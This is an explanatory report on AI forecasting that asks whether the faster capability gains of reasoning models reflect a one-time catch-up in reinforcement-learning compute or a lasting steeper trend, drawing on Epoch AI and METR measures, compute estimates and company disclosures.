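# Reasoning-model gains in AI forecasts: a one-time catch-up or a lasting faster trend

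## How reasoning models are trained and how their progress is measured

A reasoning model is a large language model trained, by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first widely known one, o1-preview, in September 2024. AI systems began to improve faster at around the same time. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a report from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, finds strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures of ability, apparently driven by reasoning models. Forecasters disagree about whether this is a one-time gain from a new training method that companies started at a small scale and expanded very quickly, or the pace to expect from now on.

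### From pretraining to long answers

Every reasoning model starts with pretraining, in which a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. Pretraining gives the model broad knowledge and fluent language, but it helps much less with problems that take many steps. Epoch AI notes in a primer on reasoning models that the original GPT-4 gained little from simply being told to think for longer.

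Reasoning RL, short for reinforcement learning, comes next. Most leading laboratories publish little about how they do it. The Chinese company DeepSeek is the main exception: DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, took a pretrained model and put it through the same loop 10,400 times. At each step the model wrote 16 separate attempts at each of 32 questions in fields such as mathematics and coding. A program then graded all 512 attempts by comparing the final answer with the known one, or by running the code against test cases. Apart from a reward for correct formatting, only the outcome counted, and nobody marked the reasoning in between. The algorithm then scored each attempt against the others at the same question:

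$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$. Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more probable and those with a negative $A_i$ less probable. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so $A_i$ is +1.73 for each right attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 attempts are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. Reasoning RL therefore needs a steady supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time.

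During the training run, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The answers grew much longer and began to include checks and changes of approach, although length itself was not rewarded. Presumably longer attempts were right more often, so training reinforced them.

Each new token takes another pass through the network, so a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning needs roughly a hundred times the inference compute of one that answers in 100. Differences in length also make models harder to compare, because a higher score can come from better training or just from longer answers.

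### Compute and its logarithm

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. In a May 2025 article on how far reasoning training could scale, Epoch AI applied this rule to the RL stage of Phi-4-reasoning, a small Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters. The stage had 90 steps, each with 64 problems and 8 attempts per problem. At a guessed 10,000 tokens per attempt, it used about 460 million tokens and $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. The article's estimate for DeepSeek-R1's RL stage is $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, about a fifth of the compute used to pretrain the model. That is about four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above Phi-4-reasoning's RL stage and at least two below the largest training runs of the time, which exceeded $10^{26}$ FLOP.

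Charts of capability usually put compute on a logarithmic axis, where each factor of ten takes up the same width, because each factor of ten tends to buy about the same improvement. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, wrote the relation as

$$C = k \log F + b$$

where $C$ is a model's capability, $F$ its training compute and $b$ the quality of the methods. Across three generations of Meta's Llama models $k$ averaged 0.168 (with natural logarithms), so ten times the compute added about 0.39 units. That is a little under half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 and GPT-5 of August 2025. The figure is rough, since $k$ ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 between generations. OpenAI's published curves for o1 have a similar shape for reasoning RL, at least on mathematics.

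Under this formula, the speed of progress depends on the growth *rate* of compute. If $F$ quadruples every year, $C$ rises in a straight line. If $F$ then only doubles every year, $C$ rises more slowly, even though each year's model still uses more compute than the last. Only a faster rise in $b$ can make up the difference.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Capability is harder to measure than compute. A benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, stays informative for a few years at most. In Epoch AI's data, the small model Llama 2-7B scored 17% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and GPT-4 scored 92%, leaving almost no room for better models to score higher. On a mock version of the AIME, GPT-4 scored 1% and GPT-5 scored 91%. Neither test alone can measure the gap between Llama 2-7B and GPT-5.

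The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins such tests into one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability (its ECI). $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model should score 50%, and $\alpha_b$ is a slope that sets how sharply scores rise around that point. Epoch estimates all of these together from a large table of scores, using models evaluated on several benchmarks to link the easy benchmarks to the hard ones. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so it doesn't assume a trend.

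The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between them. The gain in a test score per ECI point depends on the test, even when two tests have the same estimated difficulty, as do WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. A model that moves from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, or about two percentage points per ECI point, but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, or nearly five. The scale is meant to be linear, so that ten points are equally impressive anywhere on it, though Epoch AI says this is true "in theory".

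A single number also doesn't show which kinds of task a model is better or worse at. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower than predicted on one that uses images.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures progress in units that are easier to picture. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, paid skilled professionals to do a collection of computer tasks and timed them. One task, which takes three seconds, is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. Fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster takes eight hours. AI models then attempted the same tasks several times each, and the researchers fitted a curve for each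 model:

$$p = \sigma\big((\log h - \log t)\cdot\beta\big)$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI formula, and $\beta$ sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, $h$, is the task length at which its chance of success is one half. If the horizon doubles from one hour to two, the model has the same chance of success on two-hour tasks as it previously had on one-hour tasks. When Epoch launched the ECI, a doubling of the horizon corresponded to about 5 ECI points.

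The horizon measures task difficulty. METR (2026) has tried to correct the common misreading that it is the length of time an AI can work unsupervised. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times used in the measure come from contractors new to the project, who are slower than someone who knows the code.

Two doublings of the time horizon may not be equal steps. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This could matter a good deal for the recent speed-up, because leading models crossed that easier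 range between 2023 and early 2025, just as the speed-up began. But when Nguyen and Fithian estimated the models' abilities directly, without converting them to minutes, the results followed METR's original curve almost exactly. The uneven difficulty is therefore more of a problem for reading the horizon literally in minutes than for the shape of the trend.

The scale is less reliable at its upper end. METR (2026) enlarged the collection to 228 tasks in January 2026, of which 31 take eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only 5 of those. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its running page of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Choices in the analysis also matter more at the upper end. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and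 older models' by less. So the measure is least reliable for the newest models, which are the ones that would show whether the fast pace has lasted.

### Why both measures lean towards programming and mathematics

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The ECI covers a wider range of subjects. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 tests, including chess puzzles and creative writing, though a large share are mathematics or coding. The list also includes METR's time horizon, so agreement between the two measures is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

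A program can check a proof or a piece of code easily and without dispute, which makes these subjects convenient for both testing and reasoning RL. Laboratories have therefore trained hardest on the kind of work that is most common in the two measures, and Epoch cautions in its April 2026 report that progress may not have sped up as much where answers are harder to verify. However, in a comparison of 15 benchmarks, Epoch AI found that models' rankings on tests from different fields correlate at 0.68, compared with 0.79 for tests within a field. Some of that correlation arises because newer models outscore much older ones on almost any test, but it still suggests that gains in mathematics and coding usually come with gains in other fields.

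### The catch-up and new-trend readings

Epoch's May 2025 article was an early argument that the faster progress is a one-time catch-up. Reasoning RL began with tiny budgets. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains. A company can increase a budget that small tenfold within months, as OpenAI apparently did between o1 and o3, but total training compute was growing only about fourfold a year. Once RL compute matches pretraining compute, it can grow only about as fast as the total, and progress should slow because gains follow the logarithm of compute. On this view, models keep the gains from the catch-up but stop improving at the faster rate.

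Those who hold the new-trend reading can accept that growth in RL compute must slow, because they doubt that it was the main cause of the gains or expect something else to take over. The same Epoch article acknowledges that better data and algorithms may have produced most of the gains so far, and improvements in these could continue past parity. Models can also use more inference compute on each task, and pretraining may start to produce larger gains again. AI systems might also speed up the research itself, which Ho and colleagues give as a reason their extrapolation could be too low. In the formula above, the speed-up comes mostly from a burst of compute growth on the catch-up reading, while the new-trend reading depends largely on a lasting faster rise in $b$.

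### Level shift and slope change

A one-time catch-up would appear as a level shift in the trend, and a lasting faster trend as a slope change. To illustrate the difference, suppose a capability score rises by 5 points a year until year 2, then by 10 points a year until year 4.

| Year | Old trend continued | Level shift | Slope change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 105 | 105 | 105 |
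| 2 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 3 | 115 | 120 | 120 |
| 4 | 120 | 130 | 130 |
| 5 | 125 | 135 | 140 |
| 6 | 130 | 140 | 150 |
| 7 | 135 | 145 | 160 |

The last two columns are identical up to year 4, so no statistical method could tell them apart until then. The jump is spread over two years of successive models, so it looks like a steeper trend while it lasts. Afterwards the level-shift series stays 10 points above the old trend, a permanent lead of two years, while the slope-change series rises further above it each year. The slope-change series reaches 160 in year 7, three years before the level-shift series.

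Real data are noisier, and published fits have the same ambiguity. In Epoch's April 2026 comparison, separate lines for reasoning models and other models fitted best, with both a jump and a steeper slope for reasoning models. A slope change would produce this pattern, but so would a catch-up still under way. The shape of the curve is also uncertain. The reanalysis *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* found that four different curves fitted the time-horizon results equally well. A straight line on the logarithmic scale reached a 125-year horizon between mid-2031 and late 2033, while a curve that bends upward could reach it as early as mid-2028.

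A forecaster who mistakes a one-time gain for a lasting faster trend will expect every later milestone too soon, and the error grows the further away the milestone is. The opposite mistake makes the predicted dates too late, so governments and companies have less time to prepare than they planned.

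## Why reinforcement learning compute could not keep growing tenfold every few months

Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, wrote the May 2025 article that put numbers on the catch-up reading. His argument about compute has four premises:

1. OpenAI's o3 took about ten times as much RL compute as o1 and came out only four months later.
2. Total training compute at the frontier, meaning the largest training runs of the time, was growing about fourfold a year.
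3. RL compute was probably less than three orders of magnitude below that frontier.
4. RL compute is part of total training compute and can't exceed it.

If all four hold, RL compute will soon approach the total, and can then grow only as fast as the total does. Josh You thought this could happen within about a year. He also wrote that progress in reasoning models "may slow down after this point as well". That is a separate and weaker claim, because it depends on what caused the progress.

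### The two growth rates

The tenfold figure comes from a chart in OpenAI's o3 livestream that plots scores on the AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, against training compute. The final o3 has ten times the compute of the final o1. The presenters didn't explain which compute they had plotted. Josh You inferred that it was RL compute alone, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart has about 10,000 times less compute than o3 and still scores around 25%. If the axis showed total compute and o3 had used $10^{26}$ FLOP, that early o1 would have used $10^{22}$, about a two-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. GPT-4 scored only 1% on a mock AIME, so the inference seems safe. OpenAI (2025) also wrote in its launch announcement that it had added an order of magnitude in training compute.

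The four-month figure is less certain. It is the gap between the two models' release dates, and the training runs may have been closer together or further apart. The gap is seven months if counted from o1-preview, which came out in September 2024. Either figure also reflects only a single step by a single company. Tenfold growth every four months amounts to a thousandfold a year, compared with about fiftyfold a year if each tenfold rise takes seven months. Josh You assumed a tenfold rise every three to five months for his projection.

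Far more data supports the fourfold annual growth of total training compute. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimated growth of four to five times a year from models released between 2010 and May 2024. Among models that ranked in the top ten by compute when they were released, growth since 2018 was 4.2-fold a year. A newer Epoch AI summary gives about fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020. The choice between these figures hardly matters here, because fourfold growth is 0.6 orders of magnitude a year and fivefold growth is 0.7, while RL compute grows by 2.4 to 4 orders a year on Josh You's assumptions.

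The same data show an earlier example of fast growth from a low base. After 2017, compute for language models grew faster than compute for AI models in general. Around mid-2020 the largest language models caught up with the largest AI models of any kind, and growth in their compute then slowed to about fivefold a year. Epoch AI suggested that the catch-up likely explains the slowdown, though its estimate of the slowdown's date ranges from April 2019 to December 2021.

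### How much RL compute models used in early 2025

OpenAI has not published the RL compute of o1 or o3, so Josh You looked for clues in models whose developers had disclosed more.

| Model | RL compute (FLOP) | RL relative to the model's pretraining | Orders of magnitude below $10^{26}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | about $6 \times 10^{23}$ | about 20% | 2.2 |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | about $10^{23}$ | under 1% | 3 |
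| Phi-4-reasoning | under $10^{20}$ | under 0.01% | more than 6 |

The last column uses $10^{26}$ FLOP because the largest training runs had just passed that level.

DeepSeek-R1 is the most useful comparison, since its benchmark scores were close to o1's. Its figure comes from Ege Erdil, who worked it out in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* soon after the model's release. He multiplied the number of training steps, questions per step, attempts per question and tokens per attempt, and then the 37 billion parameters that the model uses for each token and 8 FLOP for each of those parameters:

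$$8{,}000 \times 1{,}024 \times 64 \times 4{,}000 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times 8 \approx 6 \times 10^{23}$$

The 8 replaces the usual 6 because DeepSeek's design needs extra arithmetic when generating text. DeepSeek had not yet disclosed the numbers of questions and attempts, so Erdil took those numbers from one of the company's earlier papers and called them his biggest source of uncertainty.

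The later version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports 512 attempts per step, 128 times fewer than Erdil assumed. With that figure and 10,400 steps, his formula gives about $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. Allowing for longer answers and a second, shorter round of RL brings the total to roughly $10^{22}$ FLOP.

DeepSeek also disclosed GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour), which give a different estimate. The two rounds of RL took 142,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips. Josh You's method for converting such figures assumes that a chip runs at 30% of a peak speed of about $10^{15}$ operations a second, which gives $1.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1. The earlier, lower estimate could also fit these hours if the chips ran at only a few percent of their peak speed. That is possible, because writing long answers one token at a time leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle, although Erdil had thought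 such low use unrealistic. On either estimate, DeepSeek-R1 used considerably less RL compute than the 2025 argument assumed, and the gap to the frontier was about 2.8 or 4 orders of magnitude instead of 2.2.

The other two models are weak evidence of where OpenAI stood. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) reports that the RL stage for Nvidia's Ultra model took about 140,000 hours on H100 chips. Nvidia had first trained the model to imitate solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft did much the same with solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini, according to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025). Its imitation stage used 16 billion tokens, or about $1.3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. That is about thirty times the compute of the later RL stage, which only the "plus" version of the model went through. The figures for both models leave out the RL compute that DeepSeek and OpenAI had already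 used to train the models being copied, and a company at the frontier has no stronger model to copy.

Josh You concluded that o1 and probably o3 were still below the scale of the largest training runs, but probably not by many orders of magnitude. He based his timing on the assumption that the gap was "less than three" orders of magnitude. The revised figures for DeepSeek-R1 weaken that assumption somewhat but don't refute it, since o1 was probably a bigger model than R1 and o3 used ten times as much RL compute as o1.

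His remaining evidence came from *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that spending on the RL stage was small at every company and that companies were rushing to raise it to "hundreds of millions and billions" of dollars. DeepSeek-V3, the pretrained model under DeepSeek-R1, cost about $6 million for $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. At that price, hundreds of millions of dollars buys on the order of $10^{26}$ FLOP. If the typical RL stage then cost around $1 million, its compute was a little over two orders of magnitude below the frontier, close to the 2.2 that Josh You's figure for DeepSeek-R1 implies. However, it isn't clear whether Amodei had a particular model in mind when he mentioned $1 million, or how much he knew about other companies' spending.

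Amodei called this moment a "crossover point" in two senses. In one passage, he meant that a powerful new method was early on its scaling curve and could therefore improve quickly. In another, he meant that several companies could temporarily make good reasoning models because none had to spend much yet. He expected the second situation to end soon as spending rose, but he didn't predict that progress would slow. In the same essay, he wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.

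### Working out the time to parity

The time to parity depends on the size of the gap and on how fast it closes. Let $G$ be the gap between RL compute and the frontier, in orders of magnitude. RL compute grows by $g_R$ orders a year and the total by $g_T$, so the gap shrinks by the difference each year, and it closes after

$$t = \frac{G}{g_R - g_T}$$

years. Take the original estimate for DeepSeek-R1 as the starting point, so that $G$ is 2.2. With RL compute growing tenfold every three months, $g_R$ is 4, and the gap closes in $2.2 / (4 - 0.6) = 0.65$ years, or about 8 months. With a tenfold rise every five months, $g_R$ is 2.4 and the answer is $2.2 / (2.4 - 0.6) = 1.22$ years, or about 15 months. Counted from May 2025, that puts parity between January and August 2026. Josh You gave a similar date in a footnote, where he wrote that RL compute would probably converge with the frontier by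 2026.

Other starting assumptions move the date a good deal. The table gives the months to parity if the total grows fourfold a year.

| Starting gap (orders of magnitude) | RL compute tenfold every 3 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (ten times the original R1 estimate) | 4 | 8 | 13 |
| 2.2 (original R1 estimate) | 8 | 15 | 24 |
| 2.8 (R1 from GPU-hours) | 10 | 19 | 30 |
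| 4 (R1 from the number of attempts) | 14 | 27 | 43 |

If the estimated starting level is off by a factor of ten, the time needed to close the gap changes by about four to seven months at the growth rates Josh You used. At those rates, even the widest gap in the table closes in a little over two years. The times in the right-hand column are much longer, but they are based on slower growth in RL compute, about fiftyfold a year, so the growth rate would have less far to fall.

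Only the date of the slowdown in compute growth was ever uncertain. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford also expected this slowdown, writing that such large increases had been possible only because reinforcement learning started from a very low base, and that they would soon be impractical.

### Pretraining compute or the whole budget

Some writers use "parity" to mean that RL compute equals the pretraining compute of the same model, while others compare RL compute with all the compute a company has for training. Josh You compared it with the total compute of the largest training runs by any company. His colleagues made the argument again in September 2025, in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. They wrote that tripling post-training compute, most of which is now RL, would soon be like tripling "the entire compute budget", and that growth in post-training compute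 could not continue for much more than a year.

For a single model, the two definitions give nearly the same date. When RL compute equals pretraining compute, it is half of the total, so it can at most double before it uses the entire total. At the old pace, that doubling, or 0.3 orders of magnitude, would take one to two months.

The choice of model makes a bigger difference. DeepSeek's RL stage took about 5% as many GPU-hours as the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3, so by that measure DeepSeek needed only a twentyfold increase for RL to match its own pretraining. The largest training runs at other companies were much further away. A company in this position can keep increasing RL compute after that point, either by pretraining a larger model or by letting RL take more than half of the compute. Its total compute limits this growth, since there is no technical barrier when the two stages are equal.

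A company could also temporarily raise the total by moving compute from research to its final training run. According to estimates in Epoch AI's September article, OpenAI's spending on research and training compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, while training xAI's Grok 4, the largest known run of the time, cost around $500 million. A company that cut its experiments to a minimum could afford a final run perhaps ten times larger. It could do this only once, and at the old pace of growth this would postpone the slowdown by four to seven months.

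Growth in total training compute may itself slow, however. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of recent growth to longer training runs, and runs of much more than a year seem unlikely. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else made up the difference, the total would grow a little under threefold a year, and after parity, growth in RL compute would have to slow too.

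### Limits that could come before parity

RL might also stall earlier for lack of suitable problems. Josh You pointed out that it is hard to find, write or generate enough difficult and varied ones. The supply also shrinks as models improve and more problems become too easy to learn from. Before the RL stage of *Llama-Nemotron*, for example, Nvidia's engineers had a smaller model in the same family try every question eight times, and they threw out those it solved at least 75% of the time. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* reports that RL on mathematics problems stopped helping after 90 steps. Microsoft's researchers suspected that the model was already near its ceiling, but they had also cut off answers at about 31,000 tokens, which may have held it back. In May 2025, it was still very uncertain how much RL would help outside mathematics and programming, if at all.

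The estimates also leave out the compute used for research. Before a company commits to a large RL run, it has to test which problems, grading methods and training settings work, and those tests may use far more compute than the run itself. Josh You expected this overhead to shrink somewhat as the method matured, but warned that RL might not scale as far as expected if the overhead didn't shrink. He later told the publication Transformer, for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that companies were "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments".

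GPT-5 is a likely example of both limits. In its September article, Epoch AI judged that OpenAI had expanded post-training on a fairly small model as far as it could in the time available. Going further would have required training data OpenAI lacked, or more experiments than it had the compute or time to run. If this is right, something other than money for the final run limited RL compute in mid-2025, and growth could have slowed well before parity.

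OpenAI's researchers and Amodei, however, were confident that they could expand RL quickly. Josh You gave their confidence some weight because they knew how the next models were turning out, and he thought it very likely that o3 was not at the ceiling in either compute or ability. The researchers and Amodei also had a commercial interest in sounding optimistic, but they were right on this point, as later models have far outperformed o3.

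### From slower compute growth to slower progress

After parity, RL compute grows by about 0.6 orders of magnitude a year instead of 2.4 to 4, or roughly a sixth to a quarter of its former rate. The effect on capability depends on how models improve with more RL compute.

If every tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same amount, say 5 points on some scale, then growth in RL compute adds 12 to 20 points a year during the catch-up and 3 points a year afterwards. Josh You had some grounds for assuming such a relation, because OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's plot of accuracy against training steps look roughly like this. But they all cover mathematics or coding, and he knew of no rigorous study of how RL scales. If each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, the slowdown is sharper and starts earlier.

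*Improvements in 'reasoning' AI models may slow down soon, analysis finds*, a press report on the article, said that performance gains from standard training were quadrupling every year and those from RL were growing tenfold every three to five months. Those are growth rates of compute, not performance. Performance can grow much more slowly, with the logarithm of compute. In Amodei's illustration, a $1 million model might solve 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%, so spending a hundred times as much triples the score.

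RL compute is also only one source of progress. In simplified form, the yearly gain in capability is

$$\Delta C = k_R\, g_R + k_P\, g_P + a$$

where $k_R$ and $k_P$ are the gains from a tenfold increase in RL compute and in pretraining compute, $g_R$ and $g_P$ are the growth rates of the two in orders of magnitude a year, and $a$ is the gain from better data and methods. Premises about compute only show that $g_R$ has to fall. To conclude that progress slows a lot, one also has to believe that $k_R\, g_R$ was a large part of the sum and that nothing else grows to replace it.

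The argument depends most on the size of that part. If RL compute grew tenfold every four months before parity, its growth afterward drops to a fifth of that rate. If everything else stays the same, overall progress changes as follows.

| Share of earlier progress due to growth in RL compute | Rate of progress after parity, compared with before |
|---|---|
| 25% | 80% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 40% |
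| 100% | 20% |

A forecaster who puts the share at a quarter should expect a slowdown that is hard to spot in noisy data, but with an estimate of three quarters, they should expect progress to slow by more than half.

The step from o1 to o3 can't show how much of the improvement came from more training compute, because too much else changed at once. OpenAI raised both training compute and inference-time reasoning by an order of magnitude, and also used RL to teach o3 to use tools such as web search and a Python interpreter. Better data and algorithms may have mattered more than compute, as Josh You acknowledged, and such improvements can be large. Amodei guessed that better methods and hardware together were cutting the cost of reaching a given level of ability about fourfold a year. That rate matches the yearly growth in total training compute, and parity would not directly stop these improvements.

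While RL runs cost $1 million, a large company can afford to try hundreds of variations at full scale. Once a run costs hundreds of millions, the company has to test new ideas on smaller models and hope they carry over to larger ones. If many of the early improvements came from cheap trial and error, $a$ could fall along with $g_R$, and the table would understate the slowdown.

Faster growth in pretraining compute can offset some of the loss from slower RL growth. In the example with a gap of 2.2, RL starts at 0.6% of the total. If it grows tenfold every four months, it reaches half of the total after about nine and a half months. The total triples in that time, but pretraining compute grows only by half because RL takes most of the increase. After parity, pretraining compute can grow fourfold a year again, so $g_P$ rises as $g_R$ falls. How much of the loss this offsets depends on $k_P$,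 the gain from a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

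## How close reinforcement learning compute has come to parity

On Josh You's assumptions, RL compute should have reached parity between January and August 2026. This is hard to check because the leading American companies publish little about training compute. The evidence is a few remarks by company staff and some outside estimates, which depend on guesses about hardware and prices.

### xAI's statements about Grok 4

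xAI came close to announcing parity in July 2025. When it launched Grok 4, it said that it had used ten times as much RL compute as for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. The company had trained the model's reasoning on Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs, "at pretraining scale", in the words of Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding*. Suppose that both models had the same pretraining compute and that Grok 4's RL compute was equal to it. Grok 3's RL compute was then a tenth of its pretraining compute. RL's share of the total rose from 9% to 50% in about five months, while the total grew only 1.8-fold.

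These numbers are much less reliable than they look. The tenfold figure comes from a slide with no labels on its vertical axis, and the newsletter Interconnects warned against treating it as precise. xAI also said that better infrastructure and algorithms had made its training compute six times as efficient. If the slide already counted that gain, the physical increase in RL compute was less than twofold. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, a news article from the time, reported that Grok 4 took over ten times as much total processing power as the previous model, which conflicts with a 1.8-fold increase. The writer may have mistaken the RL figure for the total. xAI had not published a technical description that could settle the matter.

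### Why FLOP, GPU-hours and dollars give different answers

A chip does much less arithmetic per hour while a model writes its RL attempts one token at a time than during pretraining, when the model processes thousands of known tokens at once. Grok 4's prices allow a rough estimate of the difference. xAI charged $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. If prices are proportional to chip time, writing a token takes five times as long as reading one, although the arithmetic is about the same.

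Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. If the developer trains the model on every token it generates, generation is only a quarter of the arithmetic. But each FLOP of generation takes five times as much chip time as a FLOP of training, so generation takes 10 units of chip time and training takes 6, which makes generation more than 60% of the run. In pretraining, the same 8 FLOP would take 8 units instead of 16, so RL is half as efficient. If the developer discards most attempts without training on them, RL's efficiency falls towards a fifth of pretraining's. A company that uses equal GPU-hours for the two stages would therefore do a fifth to a half as many FLOP in RL as in pretraining.

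Whether Grok 4's RL compute reached parity with pretraining could depend on whether compute is measured in GPU-hours or FLOP. If pretraining took $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, 200,000 GPUs running at 30% of a peak speed of $10^{15}$ operations a second each would finish it in about 58 days. RL would need 116 days to use the same number of FLOP at half that efficiency, and 290 days at a fifth. Grok 4 came out about 140 days after Grok 3, so xAI had plenty of time to reach parity in GPU-hours, but it could have reached parity in FLOP only if RL ran fairly efficiently on most of the cluster for most of that time.

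The gap between the GPU-hour and FLOP comparisons was even larger for DeepSeek-R1. Its RL stage took about 5% as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, but only about 0.3% as many FLOP, estimated from the number of attempts.

While RL compute was growing tenfold every four months, a two- to fivefold difference between units moved the date of parity by only one to three months. The choice of unit matters more as growth slows. If RL compute grows eightfold a year and pretraining compute fourfold, the ratio of RL to pretraining compute only doubles each year, and the same difference moves the date by one to more than two years.

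The same FLOP figure can also represent different amounts of chip time, because an H100 chip performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Dollars track GPU-hours only while prices are stable, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that GPU rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026.

### Which computation counts as RL

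Figures for a single model usually leave out failed runs and experiments, and it isn't always clear which training to count toward which model. A LessWrong comment, *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain as Opus 4.0*, speculates that Anthropic built several releases on one pretrained model. If so, Anthropic did pretraining once and RL several times, and each round of RL could have used much less compute than pretraining even if the rounds together used more.

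Pretraining and RL compute are also becoming harder to separate. A company can have an RL-trained model write text for the next model's pretraining, and the compute used to write it could reasonably count toward either stage. Developers facing a limit based on pretraining results could also move ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this one of his objections to OpenAI's proposal for such limits in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Jiqizhixin).

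Regular reports of how companies divide their compute would help to compare RL compute with pretraining compute. Anthropic began publishing such figures in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) that, for one week that month, safety work took about 6% of the company's research and development compute and AI-driven research about 12%, but neither category separates RL from pretraining.

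### Anthropic's models below $10^{26}$ FLOP

The most useful recent disclosure comes from Kaplan, who wrote in an article of December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, said the same on X and added that many took far less.

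McCandlish clarified on X that the figure includes RL as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post (backslashN, 2026). 机器之心 reports that Kaplan also wrote that huge amounts of compute still go into experiments, synthetic data and RL, which could mean that he left RL out of the total. The LessWrong post is a second-hand report of a short reply, but nothing in the other accounts contradicts it.

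If the figure does include RL, RL's share is still unknown. A model trained with $8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP could have spent 5% or 60% of it on RL. But the figure does put an upper bound on how fast RL compute can have grown. If RL compute started at the high or low estimate for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 ($6 \times 10^{23}$ or $10^{22}$ FLOP) and grew tenfold every four months, it alone would have passed $10^{26}$ FLOP between October 2025 and May 2026. Most Claude models released in 2026 stayed below that level even with pretraining included, so their RL compute can't have grown as fast as OpenAI's did between o1 and o3.

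Anthropic's total training compute per model has also grown less than the company once expected. In early 2025, in a note that Willison reposted, Anthropic told the academic Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a $10^{26}$ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger. Almost two years later, most of its models were still below $10^{26}$ FLOP.

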